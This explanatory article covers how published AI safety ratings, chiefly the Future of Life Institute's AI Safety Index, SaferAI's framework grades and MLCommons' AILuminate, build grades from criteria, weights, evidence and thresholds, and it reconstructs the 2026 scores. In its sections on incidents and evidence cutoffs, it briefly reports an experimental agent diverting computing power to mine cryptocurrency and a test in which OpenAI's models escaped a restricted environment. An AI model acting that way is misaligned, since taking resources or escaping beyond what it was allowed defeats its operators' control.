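# How published AI safety indices and ratings turn many criteria into grades

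## What the ratings grade and how a grade is built

An AI safety rating is a published grade for how well an AI developer, or one of its models, guards against harm. It can be a letter, a percentage, a point score or a word such as "Good". Two nonprofits, a university centre, an industry consortium and one private individual publish the best-known ratings. None of them is a regulator, and the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not have to answer their questions.

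The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope of these ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since November 2024. For the latest, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on matters as different as tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and military contracts. The institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and it hopes that a public comparison will create some pressure in favor of safety.

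SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades a narrower subject, the safety framework. This is a company's published policy on how it identifies, limits and governs severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch on his own, listing actions that companies could take to make AI safer and collecting public information on what each company was doing. He announced in September 2025 that he no longer maintained the site, so its figures are becoming outdated.

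MLCommons, a consortium known for its benchmarks of AI performance, grades chat models with AILuminate. It sends prompts to a model and grades the responses. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* outlines the method. MLCommons released the first version of AILuminate on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), and has since moved to version 1.1.

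The oldest of the five is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products run. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 of their developers on how much information they make public. Openness is different from safety, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a system can perform well while its maker discloses little. But safety raters depend on disclosure for most of their evidence, and their indices are built the same way.

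| Scheme | Publisher | Object graded | Form of the result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | A company's conduct | Letter, A+ to F, with a numerical score | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | A company's safety framework | Percentage | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | A company's conduct | Percentage | September 2025, no longer maintained |
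| AILuminate | MLCommons | A model's responses to prompts | Five grades, Poor to Excellent | Version 1.0, December 2024; version 1.1 since |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM | A company's disclosures | Points out of 100 | December 2025 |

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched an index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index grades models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

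### Five steps from criteria to grade

Although these results look very different, the publishers produce them in much the same way. They choose criteria, gather evidence, score each criterion, combine the scores and set the boundaries between grades. The Future of Life Institute's report lists four steps because it counts choosing the companies as a step and groups scoring, combining scores and setting boundaries into one step called grading.

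Choosing criteria means breaking a vague quality such as safety into items that somebody can check, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy. Each item is called an indicator, or criterion. The institute's index has 37 indicators, SaferAI's rubric 65 and Stanford's index 100. Publishers usually group indicators into domains, or dimensions, and score each group before computing an overall score. They also decide how finely to divide each topic. The institute borrowed the structure of its safety-framework domain from SaferAI but made "risk governance" a single indicator, whereas in SaferAI's rubric it is a whole dimension, with separate criteria for things like internal audit and an executive in charge of risk.

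The evidence comes from what companies have made public or from tests that the publisher runs. The Future of Life Institute also uses a survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Publishers must decide how to score criteria for which they find no evidence. SaferAI gives 0% to any criterion that a company's framework never mentions.

Scoring then turns the evidence on each indicator into a value, which may be a yes or no, a percentage, or the share of a model's responses that break a rule. This step can overlap with the next, which combines the values. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers look at the evidence on all the indicators in a domain and give the domain one letter grade, so each reviewer does part of the combining mentally.

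A composite score is one number that combines the scores of several indicators or domains. Most often it is a weighted average. Each indicator has a weight, the share that it contributes to the composite, and the weights add up to one. With scores *s* and weights *w*, the composite of *n* indicators is

*C* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

An index weights its indicators even if its publisher never mentions weights. If two domains count equally towards the total, one with four indicators and the other with ten, and the indicators within each domain also count equally, then each indicator in the smaller domain carries 12.5% of the total and each one in the larger domain carries 5%. A whistleblowing policy in the smaller domain would then count two and a half times as much as an incident report in the larger one, perhaps without anyone intending it.

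The last step is to set grade thresholds, the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins. Some publishers skip this step and print only the composite score, leaving readers the difficult job of interpreting it. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and regarded his scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader called the percentages silly and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing and better than any substitute then available.

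That defence is reasonable for ranking, but the reader had found a real problem. For a single criterion, a publisher can define the scale, as Stelling and colleagues do, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A composite score has no such description. A company may score 50% by half-meeting every criterion, or by meeting half of them to the highest standard and the rest not at all.

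### Two firms, two orders

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a publisher scores two firms from 0 to 100 on three criteria.

| | Tests before release | Incident reporting | Protection against theft of the model | Mean | Weakest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 10 |
| Firm B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Firm A leads by 63 to 60 if a publisher grades each firm by its mean score, but Firm B leads by 60 to 10 if the publisher uses each firm's weakest criterion. The six scores are the same in both cases, and nobody disputes them.

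Firm A has the higher average because of compensation, which means that a high score on one criterion offsets a low score on another. It earns 60 more points than Firm B on the two criteria where it scores 90, and its failing score on protection against theft is only 50 points below Firm B's. Firm A would still tie with Firm B if it scored zero on theft, since 180 divided by three is 60.

A modest, reasonable disagreement about weights can also reverse the order. Let *w* be the weight on protection against theft, and let the other two criteria share the rest. Firm A's composite is then 90(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, or 90 − 80*w*, while Firm B's is 60 whatever the weights. The two tie at *w* = 0.375. With equal weights, *w* is about 0.333 and Firm A is slightly ahead. If a publisher thought protection against theft a little more important and raised its weight to 0.4, Firm A would score 58 and fall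 to second place.

Whether a strong score should offset a weak one depends on how the criteria relate in practice. If a thief can copy the model and strip out its safeguards, Firm A's excellent tests do little to contain the damage, and the lowest score is a better guide than the average. If the criteria measure overlapping precautions against the same accident, strength in one makes up for weakness in another, and an average is reasonable.

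The weakest-criterion rule also has drawbacks. It gives Firm A the same result as a firm that scores 10 on everything, which discards most of what the publisher found. A firm can improve its result only by raising its worst score, and one mistaken score can lower the result drastically. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is a compromise. It lets high scores partly make up for low ones, but a very low score still reduces the result sharply. It gives Firm A 43 and Firm B 60.

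Grades also depend on where the publisher sets the thresholds. If "satisfactory" begins at 62, Firm A's mean score earns that grade and Firm B's does not. If it begins at 60, both firms are satisfactory, and if it begins at 65, neither is. The same three-point difference can therefore separate the firms by a whole grade or not at all.

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both use averages, so in their overall results a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Publishing the separate grades beside the overall grade partly solves this problem. On the institute's July 2026 scorecard, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud has a D- overall, a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Readers who care more about one of those areas can use its grade and ignore the D-.

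### Conduct, documents and models

Publishers also differ in what they grade. A company grade covers what a developer does, a policy grade covers what it has promised in writing, and a model grade covers how one product responds to a set of prompts. A developer can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

Company grades come closest to what most people want to know, but they rest on the least reliable evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so its panel often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns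 that the scores are not a certification of how safely individual models perform in use.

A policy grade is based entirely on what a company has written. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a safety framework typically covers how the company analyses the ways its systems could lead to catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about their capabilities, which safety measures it considers adequate at a given level of capability, and how it intends to ensure that it keeps to all this. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, leaving out research papers and model cards (the fact sheets that companies release with a model), partly because a framework is a formal commitment and partly because large companies publish much more than small ones.

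They also describe how such a grade can mislead. A company that does more in private than it documents could score below a competitor with weaker practices and clearer documents. A company may also break its commitments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Even commitments that are kept may do little for safety, since the criteria cover whether a framework describes a process and not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining the capability levels that trigger extra precautions, but set those levels too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

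In reply to the first of these worries, they say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score counts against the framework whatever happens inside the company. That seems right for a regulator or an investor who has to rely on the document. But the percentage still does not measure how safe the company is, and they do not claim that it does.

Model grades rest on firmer evidence than company grades but cover much less. AILuminate version 1.0 tests text chat for twelve hazard categories, with malicious or vulnerable users who have at most moderate knowledge. Each test consists of one artificial prompt and one response. MLCommons cautions that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than that of a reference made from accessible models, not that the system is free of risk. A model can be graded "Very Good" even if its developer has no plan for a more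 dangerous successor.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, received very different grades at different levels. Two versions of Claude 3.5 received "Very Good", the highest grade that AILuminate gave to any system on its list. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, the best score of the twelve, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave its conduct a C+, the best of nine. Each result was the best or among the best, but "Very Good", 34% and C+ give quite different impressions. Some of the difference arises because AILuminate tested models of 2024, while the panel graded evidence up to June 2026. Most of it arises because the ratings use different standards of comparison. MLCommons compares models with other current models, whereas SaferAI compares frameworks with what nuclear power and aviation expect of risk management.

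The French company Mistral also received different kinds of results. MLCommons rated its Mistral Large model "Fair", and "Good" when a filter checked the model's output, so even the model grade depends on what surrounds the model. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Mistral an F and the lowest score of the nine. Mistral had promised a safety framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but had not published one when Stelling and colleagues wrote SaferAI's paper. They graded only companies that had, so Mistral has no grade there. The missing framework also lowered its score from the Future of Life Institute.

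A company grade can also include assessments of safety frameworks and models. Safety frameworks are one of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's index, and four of the nine indicators in its current harms domain are models' results on other organisations' safety benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud's C- in current harms partly reflects benchmark results that the institute calls stronger than expected. When a company grade and a model grade agree, it may be partly because both use the same type of evidence.

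## Choosing the criteria and the evidence

Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, wrote 37 indicators and filled in the evidence sheets the review panel works from before reviewers gave any grades. These choices limit what can raise or lower a grade.

The staff picked companies by their rank in April 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, and by whether they were still investing in new frontier models. They also considered region, since the institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company and is new to the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

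### The 37 indicators

| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall grade per indicator, if weighed equally |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous capabilities; methods for drawing out a model's full abilities in those tests; trials of how far a model helps people cause harm; independent review of the tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws | 2.8% |
| Current Harms (9) | Results on four outside collections of safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; major incidents and the response to them; military use | 1.9% |
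| Safety Frameworks (4) | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety (4) | Strategy; internal monitoring and control of models; technical safety research; support for outside researchers | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability (4) | Company structure and mandate; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy; reporting culture and track record | 4.2% |
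| Information Sharing (10) | Publication of system prompts (a model's standing instructions); publication of a specification of intended behaviour; reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process; the EU's code of practice; the Seoul safety commitments; answering the institute's survey; endorsing the Superintelligence Statement; incident reporting to governments; openness about extreme risks; policy engagement | 1.7% |

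The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores, and the last column divides each domain's sixth equally among its indicators. Reviewers may weight the indicators as they like, so these percentages are only a starting point. With equal weights within each domain, the three whistleblowing indicators together make up 12.5% of the overall grade, and the four sets of benchmark results make up 7.4%.

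The choice of domains matters even more. The Existential Safety domain concerns the control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. Every company's grade in this domain was its lowest or tied for its lowest. If Anthropic's D+ here counts as 1.3, its other five domains average about 2.9, which would earn it a B- overall instead of a C+. The widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on including this domain.

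There is a good reason to include it. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous edition, that all eight companies then in the index were explicitly racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. It is fair to ask such companies how they would control the result, but less obviously fair to ask Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor".

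### How the list has changed

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its list of indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two. Some indicators are clearly later additions because their subjects did not exist when the index began in late 2024. The G7 launched its reporting framework in February 2025, and the Superintelligence Statement appeared in October 2025. The second edition came out on 14 July 2025, so the indicator on the statement must have joined the list in December, within about two months of the statement's release.

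Both new indicators belong to Current Harms. One records publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. Reviewers were already marking companies down for such incidents. Cumming reported that Current Harms grades had fallen considerably by December 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The new indicator gives the panel an entry for every company, including those whose incidents attracted less attention.

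Someone still has to decide what goes in each entry. Google's includes lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company. Mistral's includes the theft of its own source code. Anthropic's begins with an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected and made public. A company that investigates misuse and publishes the results therefore gives reviewers evidence they can count against it. Reviewers can also give credit for the response, as they did when Alibaba Cloud dealt with an experimental agent that had diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

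The other new indicator, military use, combines how much a company supplies to armed forces with the policies and safeguards that govern the work. A company can do well on one and poorly on the other. Anthropic entered defence work early, but in February 2026 it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk. A reviewer could reasonably count this record for or against the company.

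The institute says it included the indicator because failures in military use can cause loss of life rather than commercial harm, and because defence contracts can encourage companies to put speed before safety. eWeek cautions that the panel's finding is an assessment of policy shifts and does not show that military use alone makes a model unsafe. Google, OpenAI and xAI had received Pentagon awards in July 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, but the institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

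### Whistleblowing as governance

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether outsiders can read a company's policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can in practice raise concerns safely. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and whether it obliges the company to put safety above profit. Sixteen of the survey's questions, almost half, are also about whistleblowing, and only three are about the use of models inside the company.

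The institute says it designed the survey to fill gaps in public information, including on whistleblower protection, and chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. Another reason to emphasize whistleblower protection is that outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its own safety work, so they depend on employees who are free to contradict it.

Using several indicators also allows reviewers to compare policy with practice. They considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and had suppressed dissent in other cases. They found that practice also fell short of policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. However, the domain's indicators cover less than its name suggests. The governance grade mostly reflects how a company treats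 dissent, rather than how it is run more broadly. The index assesses who inside a company can stop a release mainly under another domain, Safety Frameworks.

### Does the institute's advocacy enter the score?

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company or its people endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

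In defining this indicator, the institute describes the letter as endorsed by a broad coalition and leaves out its own part. But it lists the letter among its projects on its website, and elsewhere in the July 2026 report it calls the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement", using its own initials. In February 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety legislation. Cumming's announcement of the December 2025 grades included a complaint from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that US AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants".

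A critic can therefore object that part of the score measures agreement with the publisher. A company may think a ban unworkable and still test its models carefully, and a chief executive can sign a letter without changing anything at the company. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only leader of the nine companies who has signed, yet the panel gave Z.ai failing grades on risk assessment, existential safety and governance. A few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but no leaders.

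The objection also applies to other indicators in the domain. On the institute's scale for reviewers, an A requires a company to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards in public and in legislation, while a mixed or neutral position on regulation corresponds to a C. Reviewers also consider how openly a company's leaders speak about catastrophic risks. Mensch, who says that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", is bound to do badly on this whether or not he is right.

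The institute defends considering endorsements of the statement by arguing that they publicly commit people to restraint and strengthen a norm of precaution, especially when they come from leaders. On lobbying, it says developers have unique expertise and credibility with governments, so their record on particular bills can show which of them want sensible protections. It leaves the scoring to outside experts, who do not have to give the statement any weight. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

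The published grades suggest that the statement made little difference. Z.ai's chief executive signed it and Z.ai answered the survey, Alibaba Cloud did neither, and both companies received a D for Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighed the ten indicators equally, moving a company from F to A+ on one of them would add at most 0.43 to its domain score and 0.07 to its overall score. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not of any other neighbours in the ranking. If the critic also rejects the survey and the indicators on extreme risks and on policy engagement, all four together could add at most 0.29, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

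The objection is right about what these indicators measure but explains little of the ranking. The institute could address much of the objection by publishing endorsements beside the grade without counting them as evidence for it. The same signature can now count twice, because the institute lists Zhang's endorsement again in Z.ai's entry on openness about extreme risks.

The survey indicator is easier to defend, because answering can expose a company to criticism. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the institute recorded this on its grading sheet. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use of its models. It disclosed that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that it assess the risks before such use begins. Companies that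 say nothing avoid such findings, and giving some credit for answering helps to correct that.

### Public documents and a survey

Most of the evidence is public. The institute's staff read model cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews and testimony to legislators. They prefer companies' own documents to secondary accounts, but use investigative journalism for practices that companies have not disclosed. They also take benchmark results and some analysis from other organisations.

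The institute supplements this with a survey, which it emailed to companies on 20 April 2026. The methodology gives the number of questions as 35, but the survey's instructions give it as 34. Most are multiple choice, and companies may skip any that they find difficult or inconvenient. The institute asks them not to send confidential information because it publishes all the answers in full after grading. The survey therefore reveals facts that companies had not bothered to publish, but not confidential ones. Two questions in the latest version cover companies' ties to the outside evaluators who test their models, including money, governance and commercial dependence, so that reviewers can judge how independent the tests were.

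The institute has to take survey answers on trust, as it does companies' other reports. For example, its entry on the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, records that Anthropic has fully implemented most of its framework, based on Anthropic's own survey answer. Court cases and news reports provide a partial check, but many of their claims are disputed. The institute warns reviewers that some entries on military use come from contested or unverified reporting, and it often prints a company's denial beside the allegation.

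Evidence collection closed on 3 June 2026, the day the reviewers received the grading sheets. This gave everyone the same deadline, but the grades were already slightly out of date when they appeared in July. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and the institute discusses it in the report's introduction, but the panel graded the company's risk assessment on Claude Opus 4.7. A test in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment, which eWeek was citing by August, also came too late to affect the grades.

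The evidence on a company can also cover more than one model. The institute used Grok 4.1 for xAI's risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for its protection against fine-tuning and Grok 4.3 for its benchmark results. For DeepSeek it used V4 in some places and V3.2 in others. This is hard to avoid when the institute takes results from several outside sources with different schedules, but it means a domain grade can describe a mixture of models.

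### How reviewers treat silence

Most companies provide no evidence for some indicators. SaferAI scores every omission as 0%, while the Future of Life Institute mostly lets its reviewers decide how to treat missing evidence, and the treatment varies by indicator.

A company that publishes nothing about its tests for dangerous capabilities can receive an F, the grade the institute's scale reserves for companies with no credible assessment. The institute found no account of such tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and gave all three an F. Z.ai, which had published no details of its tests for biological and chemical risks, also received an F.

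By contrast, silence about fine-tuning works in a company's favor. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and it can remove the model's safeguards. If a company publishes nothing about whether outsiders can fine-tune its best model or download its weights, the institute assumes that they cannot. The assumption is sensible, since a company that offers such access normally advertises it.

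Safety frameworks fall in between. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published none, and the institute says that they gained only a little credit for signing commitments written by others, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Dedicated safety teams raised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D-, while the other two received an F. A company can therefore get a low passing grade in this domain without publishing a framework.

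The reviewers disagreed most clearly about whistleblowing. Some saw "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. A lack of reported retaliation counted for little in the final grades. All three companies received an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud received a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

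How much can be inferred from missing information depends on whether anyone would have reason to disclose it. A company that has tested its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities has every reason to say so, so a company's silence is fairly good evidence that it has not. But a company will want to hide retaliation, and the victim may be afraid to speak, so little can be inferred about the company from a lack of reports. The reviewers who found nothing to evaluate were probably right, but the scale has no grade for "unknown", so they had to choose a letter or leave the grading to others.

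### Briefing the panel on China

Differences between countries make it harder to interpret a company's lack of published policies. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often follow laws, official standards and even draft rules. The institute thinks this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments. Reviewers who looked only for published policies would partly be grading companies on the usual practice in their country.

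To reduce this bias, the institute gives reviewers a short guide to Chinese regulation. The guide separates binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much each influences companies in practice. For example, a voluntary standard may carry no penalty of its own, but regulators can refer to it when judging whether a company has complied with a binding rule. Each domain's grading sheet also begins with a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. For comparison, the institute lists provisions of the EU's code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, and tells reviewers to treat them as context, not as a scoring rubric.

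The guide sometimes uses national rules to fill gaps that the companies have left. On watermarking, the institute records a "yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because a Chinese national standard requires them to label AI-generated content. It found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. On incident reporting, all three Chinese companies have the same entry, a summary of national rules that require them to remove and report illegal content. The institute notes that these rules do not directly concern catastrophic risks. Reviewers also cannot use identical entries to tell the three companies apart.

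Crediting a company for its country's laws helps show how well rules and companies together protect the public, but it makes the companies' own efforts harder to compare. The institute acknowledges this drawback in its recommendations, where it tells Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment and not independent leadership on safety. It also tells them that leaving existential risk entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

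The guide does not remove the tilt from the indicators. Information Sharing includes reporting to the G7, to which China does not belong, and signing the EU's code. It has no indicator for the AI safety commitments that a Chinese state research institute published in 2024, which DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud signed. Those commitments appeared only as reference material on the reviewers' Safety Frameworks sheet.

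### What the index leaves out

The institute says that its indicators cover only practices for which it could find meaningful evidence. It cannot see what companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. But a company may carefully measure how well its model can break into other people's computers and still protect its own poorly. Hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, and the index recorded the theft as an incident, so weak security can lower a grade after it has led to a breach.

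Internal use of models is another gap. The indicator on dangerous capabilities concentrates on released models, because companies disclose too little about models that only their own staff use. The reviewers still complained that companies rarely examine the risks of internal use.

Choosing indicators by the available evidence means that companies gain most from secrecy when they all withhold the same information. If one or two companies disclose a practice, the institute can make it an indicator and the others look worse for not disclosing it, whereas if none of them does, the practice drops out of the index and no company's grade suffers. The institute partly counters this by including trials of how far a model helps people cause harm, although it reports that no company ran one on the flagship model that it chose to assess. Because the grading scales set absolute standards, an indicator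 that every company fails can still lower every grade.

Safety culture is also hard to observe. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue culture by focusing on practices that companies document. The indicator on reporting culture captures part of safety culture, but mainly the part that has already led to a complaint or a lawsuit.

One reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees, and lists harms that standard benchmarks miss: psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, wrongful deaths, damage to education and to people's ability to think for themselves, concentration of power, and environmental costs. The new incidents indicator covers some of the deaths and self-harm, but only cases that somebody has publicly connected to a particular company's product. Slower and more diffuse harms, such as those to education,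 are rarely documented this way. The institute therefore advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, and plans to cover more of these harms in later editions.

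## Letter grades from an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index give each company one letter grade per domain. With six domains and nine companies, a reviewer who covered everything in July 2026 would have given 54 grades. Reviewers could also add short justifications and recommendations.

The institute assigned its seven reviewers to domains that matched their expertise, but its account of the method does not include how many graded each domain. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), at least four reviewers graded each domain. Staff picked one group for existential safety and another for current harms. They invited all reviewers to grade the other four domains, though some graded only the ones they knew best.

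The rest is arithmetic. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the GPA scale, the convention that US schools use: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, C- is 1.7, D+ is 1.3, D is 1.0, D- is 0.7 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a domain score and then averages the six domain scores. If *n*_d reviewers grade domain *d*, and reviewer *r* gives a company the grade *g*_rd, the company's overall score is

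*S* = (1/6) × Σ_d [ (1/*n*_d) × Σ_r *g*_rd ].

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, no matter how many reviewers graded it. One reviewer's grade makes up 1/24 of a company's overall score in a domain with four reviewers, but 1/42 in a domain with seven.

Reviewers also get a written description of what the letters mean in each domain. For risk assessment in 2024, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, including their likelihood, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. The descriptions covered only five letters, but the GPA scale has thirteen grades. Several domain scores in 2024 were 0.35, which is not the average of any set of seven or fewer whole letters, so reviewers did use pluses and minuses. They therefore had to decide for themselves what separated a B- from a C+.

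### The scorecards

The July 2026 panel gave these grades:

| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
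| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The reviewers' average scores can differ between companies with the same letter grade. Three companies have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute names OpenAI as the leader. It names Anthropic as the leader in the other five domains, so Anthropic's average for existential safety must be slightly higher than OpenAI's, though both have a D+.

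The overall grades in all four editions are as follows. The first two editions list Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
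| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ranked first, second and third in each of the last three editions. The companies below them move around much more. DeepSeek's score rose 0.65 between July and December 2025 and fell 0.55 in the next seven months.

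OpenAI made the largest gain in the table, from 1.32 to 2.10 between the first two editions. But the index changed a lot in that time. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), the July edition, had 34 indicators and six reviewers, down from 42 and seven in the first. The later editions are more alike, so comparisons between them are safer.

### Rebuilding the scores from the letters

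Readers can roughly check the overall scores by converting the published domain letters back into numbers and averaging them. Anthropic's six letters in July 2026 are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, compared with the published score of 2.66.

The gap arises because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and prints only the letters. A domain with a C+ may have scored 2.30 or 2.65. If the institute always rounds down to a letter, Anthropic's true average could lie anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90, and 2.66 is inside that range. The same calculation for all nine companies gives:

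| | Average of the published letters | Published score | Upper limit that the letters allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.90 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

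Every company's published score is higher than the average of its domain letter grades. If the institute rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, some published scores would probably be below the average. Averaging the letters also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01.

The table also shows that a company can get an F in a domain even if some reviewers gave it a passing grade. Mistral's published score implies that its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- for information sharing accounts for less than 1.0 of that, so the rest must come from the five domains where it got an F. At least one reviewer must have given Mistral a passing grade in one of those five.

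The 2024 edition allows a more direct test of equal averaging, because the Future of Life Institute printed the unrounded domain scores that year. Anthropic's were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, the published figure. Equal averaging also reproduces the scores of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It gives about 1.13 for Zhipu AI and 0.67 for Meta, but the institute printed 1.11 and 0.65. These differences don't change either company's letter grade, but they are too large to come from rounding, so there is probably a small error or an unexplained adjustment in those two scores.

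### Where one grade ends and the next begins

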